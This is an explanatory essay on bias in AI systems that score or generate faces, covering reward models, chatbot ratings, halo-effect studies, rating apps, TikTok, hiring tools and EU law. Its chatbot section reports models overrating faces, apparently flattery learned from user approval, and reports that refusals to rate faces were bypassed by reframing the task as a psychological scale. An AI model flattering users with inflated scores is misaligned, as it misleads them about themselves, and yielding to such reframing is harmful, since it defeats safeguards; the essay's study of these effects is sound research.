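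The researchers then used one of these reward models to guide a generator prompted with "a photo of an unattractive face". This raised the average attractiveness of the results from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, overriding the prompt. Tuning two generators on reward scores also made their faces younger and more often female. In the one generator whose results the researchers examined by race, non-white faces often became white.

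Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, found a similar change in race. An image generator builds each picture from random noise. The researchers searched for noise that would produce, for instance, a Black doctor from a prompt that mentioned only a doctor, then adjusted the noise step by step to raise the picture's reward score. Non-White people became White in 76.1% of cases with ImageReward and 89.2% with HPS, two popular reward models, while White people nearly always stayed White. When the researchers lowered the score instead, non-White people were more likely to keep their race.

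These experiments show that a reward model can cause such changes. Nobody has shown the same for the LAION cut-offs. The experiments don't show how much tuning contributed to the gaps in any commercial generator. Abdel Magid and colleagues optimised single pictures, whereas developers tune a whole generator, and they relied on a program based on CLIP to judge the race of the people in the pictures.

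Developers' instructions are another possible cause. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) used prompts about beauty to generate 5,984 pictures. Of these, 86.5% showed people with lighter skin, and 74% showed people whom raters placed in a younger age group. The paper partly attributes these results to negative prompts, which list things a generator should avoid. Including "ugly" in such a list can change the faces even if the training data stays the same.

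Researchers could isolate the effect of filtering by training the same generator twice, once on pictures that scored above a cut-off and once on a random sample of the same size from the same collection. If only the first version showed wide gaps between groups, the filter would be the cause. Training a large generator is expensive, but a small one that draws only faces might be enough.

### Judging real people after seeing generated ones

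Idealised faces could affect people who never use an image generator. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* tested this with a simulated hiring task in which 570 American adults assessed applicants for a customer service job from a written profile and a picture. One group saw eight applicants with ordinary photographs, another saw the same eight photographs after light retouching, and a third saw eight AI-generated faces. All three groups also saw the same twelve other applicants, with real photographs, mixed in with the eight.

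The participants who had seen AI-generated faces would have invited 72.5% of the twelve real applicants to an interview, compared with 77.4% in the group that had seen only ordinary photographs. They also rated the applicants about 0.15 points lower for hireability and 0.17 points lower for trustworthiness, on scales from 1 to 7. Retouching had no such effect. The AI-generated applicants got slightly higher ratings than the people in the ordinary photographs, so a dislike of artificial pictures does not explain the lower ratings of the real applicants.

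The most natural explanation is contrast, since an ordinary face looks plainer after a beautiful one. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of the faces' beauty from that of their artificial origin. The AI-generated faces averaged 5.75 out of 7 for attractiveness, against 2.99 for the ordinary photographs, and the retouching was far too slight to close that gap. The two sets also had different ethnic mixes. A fourth group that saw equally attractive real people would have shown whether it matters that a computer made the faces.

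The effect in everyday life is probably smaller. The researchers chose the eight faces for their looks, and even the generator the human raters liked best averaged only 5.16.

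## Chatbots, apps and platforms that judge people by their looks

Some programs judge photographs of real people directly, whereas image generators affect people only indirectly, by changing what others expect a face to look like. Anyone can upload a selfie to a chatbot or an app and get a score within seconds. Employers and video platforms have also used software that analyses faces. Researchers have tested the chatbots, and the apps' makers advertise what they do, but most claims about platforms are based on leaked documents, a lawsuit and one engineer's account.

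### Asking a chatbot for a score

The main chatbots now run on multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text. Grandas and colleagues tested four: GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.20. They showed each model 102 face photographs from a public collection made in London. The model saw the photographs one at a time, with no memory of the others, and rated each face from 1 (much less attractive than average) to 7 (much more attractive than average). The researchers then compared these scores with existing ratings of the same faces by 2,513 people.

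In a pilot, some models refused to rate anyone, on the grounds that such ratings can be harmful. Once the researchers added an instruction that the task was to rate faces on standard psychological scales and to answer only with a number, Claude refused 10 of 612 requests and the other three models refused none. Training a chatbot to refuse a simple request for a rating is therefore not enough to stop it from rating faces.

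| Rater | Average rating | Rank correlation with the human average |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 3.02 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.3 | 4.41 | About 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.53 | About 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.69 | About 0.75 |
| Grok 4.20 | 5.21 | 0.58 |

A rank correlation measures how similarly two lists rank the same faces. Three of the models matched the average human ranking more closely than a typical person did, and Grok did about as well as one.

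This comparison favors the models because each person rated a face once, while the researchers averaged between 6 and 41 ratings per face from each model, which removes much of the random error. Grok needed 41 because its answers varied so much. A single set of its ratings had a reliability of only 0.32, compared with 0.79 for GPT and Claude. Someone who uploads a selfie gets only one answer, and by the standard correction for measurement error, a single set of Grok's ratings would correlate with the human average at about 0.34, and a single set of GPT's at about 0.68.

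The models agreed with people much less about the scores themselves. GPT's average score for the whole collection was 4.4, while people gave the same faces an average of 3.0. A woman who gets a 4.4 from GPT may therefore think she is slightly better-looking than average, when GPT has only rated her as average. Grandas and colleagues suggest that the models learned to flatter because developers trained them on answers that users approve of. No model gave any face a 1, which fits this explanation, but only Grok ever gave a 7, so some of the models may simply avoid both ends of a scale. The models may also apply a different standard for an average face, since the web pictures they learned from are often less flattering than the well-lit London portraits.

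All four models rated Black faces more favourably relative to white ones than people did, by 0.34 to 0.44 points. This is weak evidence that chatbots are less prejudiced than people, because the collection has only 13 Black faces and 69 white ones, and a few unusual faces could account for much of the difference. The models also rated men and women more similarly, with gaps of about 0.1 to 0.2 points, whereas people rated men 0.65 points below women on average. Three of the models lowered their ratings for older faces as much as people did, and Grok did so only slightly less. Grandas and colleagues speculate that developers may have trained their models to be careful about race and sex but not about age.

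All five researchers work for Qoves, the beauty-advice company, which also paid for the study. The finding that free chatbots overrate people suits Qoves, which sells its own assessments. But the researchers registered their plan in advance, and both the photographs and the human ratings came from somebody else. A bigger problem is that the study used only 102 faces from one London set and compared the chatbots with one mostly young, mostly female pool of raters. Nobody recorded the raters' ethnic or cultural background. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

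### Judgements that looks should not affect

Someone who asks a chatbot to rate a face at least knows that the rating is based on looks. It would be more worrying if looks also affected a model's answers about a person's honesty or competence, as they affect people's judgments through the halo effect.

Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025), in *Beauty and the Bias*, tested whether seven freely available models judge people by their looks. They used photographs of 462 people, each with and without a beauty filter. Human raters nearly always found the filtered version more attractive. For each picture, the model had to choose between two descriptions of the person, such as "confident" and "insecure". The 91 pairs of descriptions covered jobs, character traits and circumstances such as wealth.

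Models can favour an option because of its position in the question, so the researchers asked each question with the options in four different orders, three times per order. A face's score is the share of the 12 answers that match a chosen description. If a model describes someone as trustworthy in 6 of 12 answers without the filter and 8 of 12 with it, the score rises from 0.50 to 0.67.

On average, the filter made a statistically significant difference in 83.8% of the 91 pairs. Among the 33 pairs that set a good trait against a bad one, the figure was 92.6%, and nearly all of these differences favoured the filtered faces. (The paper's abstract gives slightly higher figures, 86.2% and 94.8%.)

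Like Hamel and Busch's counts of failed comparisons, these percentages don't measure the size of the differences. With 462 faces in each version, a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations is enough to pass the researchers' test. A model could therefore show the halo effect for nearly every trait and still treat most people much the same with and without the filter. Beauty filters also smooth the skin and can make people look younger, so some of the effect may come from apparent age rather than attractiveness.

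Across all the questions, five of the seven models' answers differed more between women and men for the filtered pictures than for the originals. For some models, the filter made differences by race and age smaller. Whenever a model's answers about typically male and female jobs differed significantly by sex, it gave the male job to men more often than to women.

A beauty filter changes many visible features at once. In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) changed one at a time to try to find out which ones matter. They generated 500 faces and edited each one, for example by adding glasses, acne or a tattoo, or by changing the clothes. Six open models then chose either the favourable or the unfavourable description from each of 25 pairs, and the researchers measured how much each edit changed the share of favourable answers.

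Most edits had small effects. Facial hair raised the share of favourable answers by about 4 percentage points, and make-up and glasses by slightly less. Acne lowered it by 6.5 points on young faces and 3.8 on elderly ones. Clothes mattered far more:

| Change to the picture | Thin people | Obese people |
|---|---|---|
| Business clothes | +9.4 points | +16.7 points |
| Worn or distressed clothes | −18.2 points | −13.7 points |
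| Gap between the two | 27.6 points | 30.4 points |

The pictures with new clothes showed the whole body, but the originals showed only the head and shoulders, so part of each change may come from the wider view. The gap in the last row largely avoids this problem because both kinds of clothing appeared in full-body pictures. A gap of nearly 30 points is large enough to reverse many of a model's answers about the same person.

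The models scored groups differently even on the unedited faces. Kolli and colleagues measured the spread between groups' average scores, where 0 means equal treatment and 0.5 is the maximum. The spread was 0.075 for age, 0.069 for body type, 0.038 for ethnicity and 0.030 for sex, so an audit that compared only races and sexes would have missed the two largest gaps. The models tended to judge elderly and obese people less favourably.

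Together, the two studies suggest that appearance has a weak but widespread influence on how these models rate character, and a strong one on how they rate wealth and style. Gulati and colleagues found that looks affected nearly every trait. In *StylisticBias*, Kolli and colleagues found that their edits raised "stylish" by 24 points and "wealthy" by 11 but left "honest", "loyal" and "trustworthy" almost unchanged on average. These results can both be right because Gulati and colleagues counted significant differences, which can be tiny, while Kolli and colleagues averaged over edits that raised ratings and edits that lowered them, which can cancel out.

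Neither study shows how a commercial chatbot would behave with more information. The models tested were fairly small, with at most about 14 billion adjustable weights, and had to choose one of two answers from a picture alone. Gulati and colleagues left out commercial models such as GPT-4 partly because the terms of use for the photographs forbid sending them to such services. Grandas and colleagues cite an experiment by Kramer (2025) that found the halo effect in ChatGPT, which is some evidence that the effect extends to commercial models.

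### Rating apps and the people who use them

Grandas and colleagues counted several dozen apps and websites that claim to rate people's looks, some with more than 7 million downloads. Many serve *looksmaxxing*, an online movement, popular with teenage boys and young men, whose followers try to improve their looks as much as possible. Their methods range from skincare to hitting their own faces in the hope of reshaping the bones. Кулецкая (2026), in *«У меня недостаточно хищный взгляд»* ("My gaze isn't predatory enough"), reports that services that assess the symmetry of the eyes, the shape of the nose and the jawline are becoming more popular in Russia too.

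The nurse Davis Austria tried three of the most popular apps, LooksMax AI, Umax and PSL, for the MedPage Today opinion piece *A Looksmaxxing App Promised I Could Be Hot in 90 Days* (2026). Austria reports that all three required a paid subscription to see the score, and one promised to make a subscriber "top-tier attractive" in 90 days. Before assessing anything, each app showed examples of success with symmetrical faces, light eyes, fair skin and prominent bones. None meaningfully checked the user's age.

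One person's test of three apps can't show how the apps score different groups, but a dark-skinned teenager can see from the examples alone what the developers regard as success. The business model is also a reason for doubt, because a company that sells a 90-day improvement plan earns more from users who believe their faces need improving.

FaceAnalysis' *Free AI Face Analysis Test & Face Score* states that its model learned from thousands of natural, bare-faced photographs rated by 60 people. That description fits the SCUT-FBP5500 dataset, whose raters were young volunteers in China. If that is the training set, a score of 6 for a user in Brazil or Nigeria estimates how those volunteers would have rated the user's face.

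The site sensibly warns users not to compare people across demographic groups and describes the score as a rough guide, not an objective measure of a person. Yet it promises a "more objective" score to anyone who uploads several photographs. Averaging their scores reduces the effect of bad lighting or an odd expression, but it does not remove the influence of the 60 raters' taste, which affects every score.

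Grandas and colleagues describe a study by Goshtasbi and colleagues (2024) that tested the accuracy of five rating websites against a panel of surgical trainees. All five gave higher scores than the panel but ranked the faces in a similar order. All the faces were computer-generated images of white women, so the study does not show how accurately the sites rate anyone else.

Other services turn the scores into a public contest. The Korea Times' *AI beauty ratings raise concerns for young people* (2026) describes services that compare users' scores live and declare a winner, while viewers in the chat mock people with low scores. *Site que transforma aparência em uma competição online gera polêmica* (Evaristo, 2026) reports that a similar site, which borrows its vocabulary from misogynist men's forums, caused a controversy in Brazil. These contests show everyone who lost, whereas Beauty.AI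 published only its winners. Losing in public is probably more harmful than getting an inaccurate score that only the user sees.

There is little direct evidence that rating apps harm people. Austria cites the psychiatrist Gene Beresin, who has seen a sharp rise in adolescent boys whose preoccupation with their looks has led to eating disorders and body dysmorphia, an obsession with flaws that others hardly notice. Shroff (2026), in *Looksmaxxing raises body dysmorphia concerns among adolescent males*, reports that 2.4% of US adults have body dysmorphic disorder and that it is strongly associated with suicidality. Shroff also warns that looksmaxxing can progress from ordinary grooming to restrictive diets, unregulated drugs and deliberate injury.

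These are good reasons for concern, but they are about looksmaxxing in general. Boys who are already unhappy with their faces may be more likely to download a rating app, so unhappiness and app use would be linked even if the app had no effect. A trial could settle whether the app causes unhappiness by giving some volunteers their scores at once and others theirs a month later, then comparing how the two groups felt in the meantime. It would have to exclude people at high risk.

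Researchers have better evidence on how boys come across this material. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, set up six TikTok accounts in the names of 13-year-old boys and used them to pause on and like videos about appearance and fitness. Faisal (2026) reports in *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos* that harmful looksmaxxing videos appeared within eight minutes and self-harm videos within five. Because the six accounts imitated boys who were anxious about their bodies, the results don't represent what the average boy sees, though they may well represent what the boys most at risk see.

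Users presumably pay for these services because they get something from them. The most practical benefit is help with choosing a profile picture. FaceAnalysis recommends this use, which avoids some of the problem with raters because the user compares pictures of the same face. Others seem to value a vocabulary that sounds like measurement. Dazed's *Why are women now talking like looksmaxxers?* (2026) reports that more women are adopting the looksmaxxing movement's language in the hope of being taken seriously. This is understandable, since people easily dismiss a woman who says she feels judged by her looks, but even when the angle of an eye has a technical name, judging it is still a matter of taste.

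### TikTok and "not attractive subjects"

People who open a rating app have asked for a rating of their looks, but a video platform could reduce someone's audience because of their looks without that person knowing.

The strongest evidence that TikTok has made such judgements concerns its human moderators rather than its software. In March 2020, The Intercept published leaked rules requiring moderators to keep videos out of the app's recommendations if the people in them had "ugly facial looks", "too many wrinkles", an abnormal body shape or other supposed flaws. *#SEGGSED*, a study of censorship on TikTok, quotes a company spokesperson, Josh Gartner, who described the rules as an early, blunt attempt to prevent bullying and said that they were already out of use when The Intercept obtained them. They may have been out of use by then, but the bullying explanation is hard to believe because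 the document gave a different reason, that unattractive people might make new users less likely to stay.

Kentucky sued TikTok in October 2024, alleging that the company had changed its recommendation algorithm to show fewer people it considered unattractive. Part of the complaint is based on internal company documents. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reports that one of them described "a high volume of … not attractive subjects" in the main feed. The complaint alleges that TikTok then changed the algorithm despite knowing that its content could reinforce a narrow ideal of beauty, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. A TikTok spokesperson condemned NPR for reporting on sealed material. NPR's reporter answered, in a conversation carried by Texas Public Radio (2024), that the documents were public when NPR obtained them.

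The quoted words are good evidence that somebody at TikTok counted unattractive people and saw them as a problem. The change to the algorithm is still an allegation by one side in a lawsuit. The published passages don't explain how TikTok decided who was unattractive. It could have used a scoring model, human labels or data on which videos viewers skipped.

In November 2026, the software engineer Ayo Omolewa claimed to have found more than 25 AI models in TikTok's app, according to 24 Horas' *La herramienta que te dice qué tan atractivo podrías ser* (2026). Omolewa says some of them estimate a person's age, sex, mood and attractiveness, and has put those on a website for anyone to try. Omolewa's own tests showed a significant bias against darker skin and older faces. TikTok has not confirmed that the models exist or how they work.

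Independent research supports part of this account. A team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison built a custom operating system to watch what TikTok does on a phone. UW–Madison's *Popular social media apps use AI to analyze photos on your phone* reports that when a user selects a photo to upload, a model automatically predicts the age and gender of the people in it. The app also runs a vision model when its camera is open and a face is in view, according to *Security and Privacy*, an article on the same research. This analysis of faces on users' phones makes an attractiveness model more plausible, but it doesn't show that one exists.

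Even if Omolewa is right about the model, its scores may not affect whose videos TikTok recommends. A company could use them to adjust a beauty filter or to pick a flattering frame as a video's cover picture. Researchers could test for an effect on reach by posting the same videos from matched new accounts, with and without a subtle change to the speaker's face, and comparing how often TikTok recommended them before viewers had time to react.

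### Facial analysis in job interviews

Job applicants have more to lose from a bad score than most people who post videos. HireVue, a US company that sells software for recorded job interviews, used to include facial analysis in its assessments. It announced in January 2021 that it had stopped, after a privacy group complained to the Federal Trade Commission. The software analysed expressions and movements, not beauty, but a program that learns from faces can also pick up other features.

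In 2021, reporters at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk demonstrated the problem in another company's interview software, which estimated personality from video. The results changed when an actress put on glasses or a headscarf, and when a bookshelf appeared in the background, although none of these has any bearing on how conscientious a person is.

There is no good public evidence that employers buy programs to rate applicants' attractiveness. They are more likely to end up using software that judges looks by accident. In countries where people attach a photograph to their CV, an employer might give whole applications to a multimodal model and ask for the best ten. The model might rely mostly on the text, but the halo studies give reason to expect that the photograph would have some influence. When many applicants are about equally qualified, even a small influence could decide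 who gets an interview. The hiring experiment in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* showed that photographs can influence human recruiters too. Removing the photographs before giving the applications to the model would be a simple precaution.

### The law at the end of 2026

In most countries, the law does not forbid an employer to prefer good-looking people. It forbids discrimination by traits such as race, sex, age and disability, so a rejected applicant usually has to show that a preference for beauty was really a preference for one of those. Some places protect appearance more directly:

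| Place | What the law protects |
|---|---|
| France | Physical appearance |
| Belgium | Physical characteristics |
| Victoria, Australia | Physical features |
| Washington, DC | Personal appearance, including dress and grooming |
| Michigan | Height and weight |
| New York City | Height and weight |
| Great Britain | Severe disfigurement, as a form of disability |

These protections cover only some of the biases found in multimodal models. The laws in Michigan and New York City would cover a model that marked down obese applicants, but not one that marked down plain faces or cheap clothes. Washington's law covers dress, although employers there may set a single dress standard for everyone.

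Legally required bias checks may not cover every trait that discrimination law protects. New York City requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, but the audit compares only sexes and racial or ethnic groups. A tool that rejected heavier applicants could break the city's discrimination law and still pass the audit. Since 2020, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when AI will analyse their video interviews and to get their consent, but this helps only applicants who can risk missing out on the job by refusing.

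The European Union's AI Act regulates programs according to their use, and since February 2025 it has banned certain uses outright. One ban covers *biometric categorisation*, the sorting of people by bodily data such as facial images, when its purpose is to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. Another covers programs that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Neither ban applies to programs that only rate attractiveness.

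MADIS, one of Beauty.AI's judges, scored entrants by their similarity to models of the same race. A company that ran such a program in the EU today would probably break the ban if the program inferred each entrant's race from a selfie. The company could avoid this by asking entrants for their race, and the ban wouldn't stop it from ranking their beauty.

The Act's second category is "high-risk" uses, which are legal under strict conditions. It includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, as well as biometric categorisation by sensitive or protected traits. Providers will have to examine their training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they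 will now apply to hiring and biometric systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products such as machinery from 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, job applicants in the EU have to rely on older laws, including the data protection rule that restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects.

In the third category, a business that uses biometric categorisation only has to tell people that it is doing so. It is debatable whether a score of 6.3 puts anyone in a category. An app that sorts its users into named tiers of attractiveness more clearly categorises them, but telling them so would change little, since they opened the app to be rated.

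Apps and chatbots that rate faces are therefore mostly free to operate in the EU as long as they handle users' data lawfully. Developers largely decide whether their chatbots will rate faces.

Platforms that rank people by looks also face few specific limits. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to disclose the main criteria behind their recommendations, including attractiveness if they give it real weight, but does not forbid the practice. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission formally accused TikTok of breaking the Act, but 24 Horas reports that the case is about design features that may encourage compulsive use.

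The protection of children has a similar gap. The Digital Services Act requires platforms that spread users' content to the public to keep minors safe. This duty would apply to a site that broadcasts live beauty contests, unless the company behind it is small enough to be exempt. An app that sends a 15-year-old's score only to that user has no such duty, because it spreads nothing to the public.

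## What an unbiased beauty score could mean

Developers who are free to score faces still need to know what a fair score would be. TechSpot reported that Alex Zhavoronkov promised to correct the bias before the next Beauty.AI contest, but he didn't describe what a correct result would look like. More dark-skinned winners would not have been enough, since a random draw could also produce them. The organisers also had no obvious standard to use, because they held both that beauty is a matter of perception and that perception is almost always biased. If both claims are true, a program can only be right about beauty by agreeing with people, and so it will almost always share their bias.

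### Two criteria that conflict

Distributional parity and error parity, the two criteria that Hamel and Busch applied to their models, have exact definitions. Let *S* be the score that a program gives a face, *Y* the mean rating of that face by some chosen pool of raters, and *E* = *S* − *Y* the program's error. Distributional parity holds between groups A and B if, for every number *t*, the same share of each group scores *t* or less:

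P(S ≤ t | A) = P(S ≤ t | B)

Error parity is the same condition for the errors:

P(E ≤ t | A) = P(E ≤ t | B)

Hamel and Busch adapted distributional parity and error parity from tests for yes-or-no decisions such as hiring. Distributional parity corresponds to giving the same share of each group a yes. They compare error parity to equal opportunity, under which people who deserve a yes are equally likely to get one whatever their group. The comparison is loose because an employer may later find out who was good at the job, but the score a face "deserves" depends only on the raters' opinions.

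Either criterion is easy to meet on its own. A program that assigns random scores meets distributional parity, and one that scores everyone two points too high meets error parity.

Since *S* = *Y* + *E*, the gap between two groups' average scores equals the gap between their average ratings plus the gap between their average errors. Under error parity the gap in errors is zero, so the gap in scores equals the gap in ratings. A program can therefore meet both criteria only if the raters themselves give the groups the same average rating.

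Four invented faces show the conflict:

| Face | Group | Mean rating | Accurate model | Error | Equalised model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | One | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | Two | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| 4 | Two | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 | +0.5 |

The accurate model reproduces every rating, so it meets error parity, but it fails distributional parity because group one averages 4 and group two averages 3. The equalised model subtracts half a point from every score in group one and adds half a point to every score in group two. This gives both groups the same scores, but it underrates group one and overrates group two.

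Now suppose a second panel rates the same faces 4, 3, 4 and 3, and neither model changes. By these ratings, the accurate model overrates group one by half a point on average and underrates group two by the same amount. The equalised model is half a point too high for one face in each group and half a point too low for the other, so it meets both criteria.

"Unbiased" is therefore an incomplete description of a beauty score until somebody says whose judgement is the standard.

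In *Race after Technology* (2019), a book about how new tools can deepen racial inequality while appearing neutral, Ruha Benjamin opens a chapter with Beauty.AI and asks whose mind its programmers were modelling. She quotes the Columbia professor Bernard Harcourt, who found the idea of a racially and culturally neutral conception of beauty "simply mind-boggling". Benjamin answers that the programs encoded the preferences of the programmers and of everyone whose data went into them. This fits a model trained on people's ratings better than it fits a wrinkle detector, though the decision to reward smooth skin was also a preference.

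Benjamin's most serious charge is that the nearly all-white list implied that darker people are unhealthy and unfit, an assumption central to scientific racism and eugenics. This is a fair criticism of how the organisers framed the contest. They presented beauty as a sign of health and then published a ranking of looks, which invites that conclusion whatever caused the ranking.

### More faces and more raters

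The organisers Zhavoronkov and Konstantin Kiselev blamed collections with too few faces from some groups. Motherboard quoted a proposed remedy, "a large centralized repository of high-quality annotated faces" from various ethnic groups, open to the public and to startups. It added that researchers often share databases without changing them, so a flaw in one collection spreads to many programs.

Adding more varied faces to the training data is the right remedy for a wrinkle detector, because people can mark the creases that the program missed. It works less well for a rating model, because it doesn't change the raters' preferences. Even with a million training faces, balanced across every group, a model could predict ratings equally well for each group and still reproduce its raters' colourism very precisely.

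Varying the raters as well, with quotas like those Hamel and Busch recommend, helps where communities disagree, but much less where they share a prejudice. Benjamin similarly argues that a Black programmer who lives among the same racial meanings as her colleagues may write software that perpetuates the same stereotypes. Benjamin also quotes a technology company's representative, who thought the team's make-up would not matter if a racist society produced the data, but that the people affected should be on the team anyway. Including them is still useful because dark-skinned raters and testers would probably notice sooner that the software was rejecting their selfies, even if they did not change the averages much.

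Taylor and colleagues warn that adding more pictures of marginalised people to the training data of image generators may worsen the harm that generators do to them, for example through fake sexual images of women. They also found that only one of the three collections of ratings behind the LAION predictor had permission from both the people who made the pictures and the people who rated them.

A repository of faces would carry a similar risk. Benjamin contrasts automatic soap dispensers, whose sensors can fail to detect dark hands, with police facial recognition, which makes Black people highly visible when they want privacy. A woman who donates her selfies so that wrinkle apps will work on dark skin may also help the police recognise people who look like her. The repository's owners could forbid such uses in a licence, but they would struggle to enforce it because any startup can download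 the collection.

### Ranking people within their own group

MADIS, the contest's similarity judge, compared entrants with models of their own race, but the contest then ranked everybody together. A consistent version would replace each person's score with her rank within her own group. Faces 1 and 3 in the example would both come first, and faces 2 and 4 would both come second. This would ensure distributional parity, since the same share of every group would score in the top tenth.

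There is a reasonable case for dividing the contest by race. Beauty.AI already separated people by age and sex. Benjamin argues that "colorblind" development is another way of building in inequality, and proposes a race-conscious approach instead. But Benjamin also describes race itself as a technology for sorting people into a hierarchy, and a contest with racial divisions would have to sort people by race before judging them.

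The same score could put an entrant with a Nigerian mother and a Norwegian father in the top 10% of one group and the top 30% of another. If she chooses her own group, she can pick the one where she ranks higher. If a program chooses for her, it has to infer her race from her face, which EU law would probably forbid. The organisers could create a mixed group, but its members might have little in common except that they don't fit the other groups.

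Small groups are a problem even when everyone's ancestry is simple. About 60 of the 6,000 entrants came from Africa, so dividing them by sex and into five age groups would leave about six in each category, too few for first place to mean much.

Ranking within groups also doesn't remove colourism. If raters prefer lighter skin, lighter-skinned people will tend to win in every group, even though the list of winners will look diverse. The organisers could divide the groups further by skin tone, but the categories would become even smaller, and contestants would be competing as representatives of a skin tone.

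Letting entrants choose their own divisions is defensible if the organizers want winners from many places, just as an international pageant has a contestant from each country. But it doesn't make the judging within a division any fairer.

### Making the scores equal

Hamel and Busch want developers to aim directly for equal scores. They acknowledge that requiring parity between every pair of groups may seem strict, but call it necessary because even slight disparities can do outsized harm to marginalised groups. One of their proposals is to train models with fairness constraints. A common version adds a penalty for unequal treatment to the error that training tries to reduce.

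Suppose that training on the four faces minimises the total squared error plus λ times the squared gap between the groups' average scores. The best solution takes some number of points *d* from each face in group one and gives *d* points to each face in group two. This costs 4*d*² in accuracy and leaves a gap of 1 − 2*d*, so training has to minimise:

4d² + λ(1 − 2d)²

The minimum is at *d* = λ/(2 + 2λ), where the remaining gap is 1/(1 + λ). If λ is 0, the gap stays at one point. If λ is 1, it shrinks to half a point, and if λ is 9, to a tenth of a point. The number λ, which can't be determined by calculation, sets how much disagreement with the raters a developer will accept in return for more equal groups.

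The best argument for this remedy is that nobody has a good reason to believe one race is better-looking than another. If raters give one group lower marks, that is evidence about the raters, the photographs or the history behind them, and a model that copies the gap is repeating an error. This argument is persuasive enough to make equal averages a sensible starting point for race.

The case for equal group averages is less persuasive when groups differ in something the standard should count. Suppose a modelling agency in one country enters 200 of its clients, while ordinary people enter from everywhere else. Forcing the countries' averages to be equal would mark the professional models down just because they entered together. Developers can avoid this by equalising scores on a separate, balanced reference set instead of among the entrants, provided its pictures of each group are similar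 in age, lighting and quality.

A deeper difficulty is deciding what the constraint should remove. Hamel and Busch want researchers to separate aesthetic judgement from ethnic features while keeping the models useful. But the features that raters respond to, such as nose shape and skin colour, vary both between groups and within them. One rater may like narrow noses on anybody, while another may dislike a group whose members tend to have wide ones. Both give the same marks, so a constraint applied to the marks treats taste and prejudice alike.

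Equal average scores across races can hide colourism, so developers might also want equal averages across finer groups. Seven races, two sexes, five age groups and six skin types make 420 combinations. A contest with 6,000 entrants would have an average of about 14 people in each, too few to show whether the groups' scores are equal.

### Reporting a spread or a personal score

Taylor and colleagues argue that any attempt to capture the aesthetic quality of a picture in one number will be "deeply flawed", and they prefer measures that describe a picture without ranking it. They consider a measure of photorealism harmless, for example, as long as developers don't treat photorealism as how pictures ought to look. The researchers who collected the photography ratings for AVA had already tried a more descriptive approach, identifying 14 photographic styles such as motion blur. Taylor and colleagues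 doubt that companies will adopt descriptive measures, because a company that admits different generators suit different tastes can't easily claim its own is the best.

The argument is about pictures in general, but it applies well to faces. A program could report that one community gives a portrait 5 on average and another gives it 3, along with how widely opinions differ within each, instead of giving it a single score of 4. Anyone who wants the overall average can still calculate it. Reporting separate scores is awkward for a contest, which needs a winner. The organisers could name a winner for each jury, but to choose one champion, they have to decide how much each jury counts.

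A program could also try to predict the taste of the person asking. *AesBiasBench* (Li, Po and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 19 multimodal models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, can match the tastes of different groups. It used 31,220 images that 438 people had rated. The models judged each image's technical quality and its appeal as positive, normal or negative, and chose one of eight emotional responses, such as awe or fear. They did this first without a description of the viewer, and then for viewers of a stated gender, age or level of education. The study compared their answers with those of real people in each group.

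The table shows which gender's answers most of the 19 models matched better.

| Judgement | No viewer described | Viewer described |
|---|---|---|
| Technical quality | Women (17 models) | Women (15 models) |
| Appeal | Women (17 models) | Women (14 models) |
| Emotion | Women (17 models) | Men (17 models) |

When judging appeal for nobody in particular, 17 models also came closest to people aged 22 to 25, and 17 came closest to people with a university education, so a chatbot's default taste is not neutral. These counts show which group each model matched best, but not how closely. The pattern may also come partly from the raters, since a large group's average opinion is steadier and easier to match than a small group's.

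Telling the models about the viewer did not reliably help. Li and colleagues give figures for 15 models on the emotional question. Stating the viewer's gender made the answers of 13 of them less like those of real women. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, similarity to men's answers rose by 0.12 and similarity to women's fell by 0.12, on a scale where 1 means identical answers. It also predicted fear more often for women, younger people and those with less education. These results look more like a stereotype of women than knowledge of what women feel.

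Larger models did better. In the InternVL2.5 family, differences between the answers for different groups shrank steadily as the models grew from 1 billion to 38 billion weights. Today's chatbots are newer than those tested and may have improved. But Li and colleagues did not study race or culture, and the models judged images of all kinds rather than people's beauty, so the results can't show whether a chatbot that knows its user is Nigerian would rate faces as Nigerians do.

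Learning from a user's own ratings is more promising than guessing from a demographic label, because much of people's taste in faces is individual. Benjamin acknowledges that personalisation doesn't necessarily have racist effects, but it could on a dating app. If most users in a city prefer light skin, an app that accurately predicts each user's taste will show dark-skinned people to hardly anyone. Reserving some places in each user's results for people outside their predicted taste seems a good compromise, though it requires someone at the company to decide that users' preferences shouldn't fully determine whom they see.

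### Not scoring people at all

The simplest answer is to stop scoring people's beauty. Harcourt's remark lends some support to this, and Benjamin warns against dismissing Beauty.AI as a harmless vanity project. She also advises against sharply separating trivial from consequential technology, since even a segregated water fountain could seem trivial to someone who ignored the system it belonged to.

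One reason to avoid the scores is that people forget where they came from. Benjamin discusses an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which everyone has a social rating, and one character tells another, "you're a 2.8 but you don't look 2.8". The characters treat a rating from other people as a natural quality that ought to be visible. This mistake is even easier to make with a beauty score, because the score is about appearance.

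Fairer scores might make this worse. In a talk, Benjamin says purported technical fixes can reinforce and even deepen existing hierarchies. A company whose rating app passed a parity test could advertise it as fair and sell scores to more teenagers.

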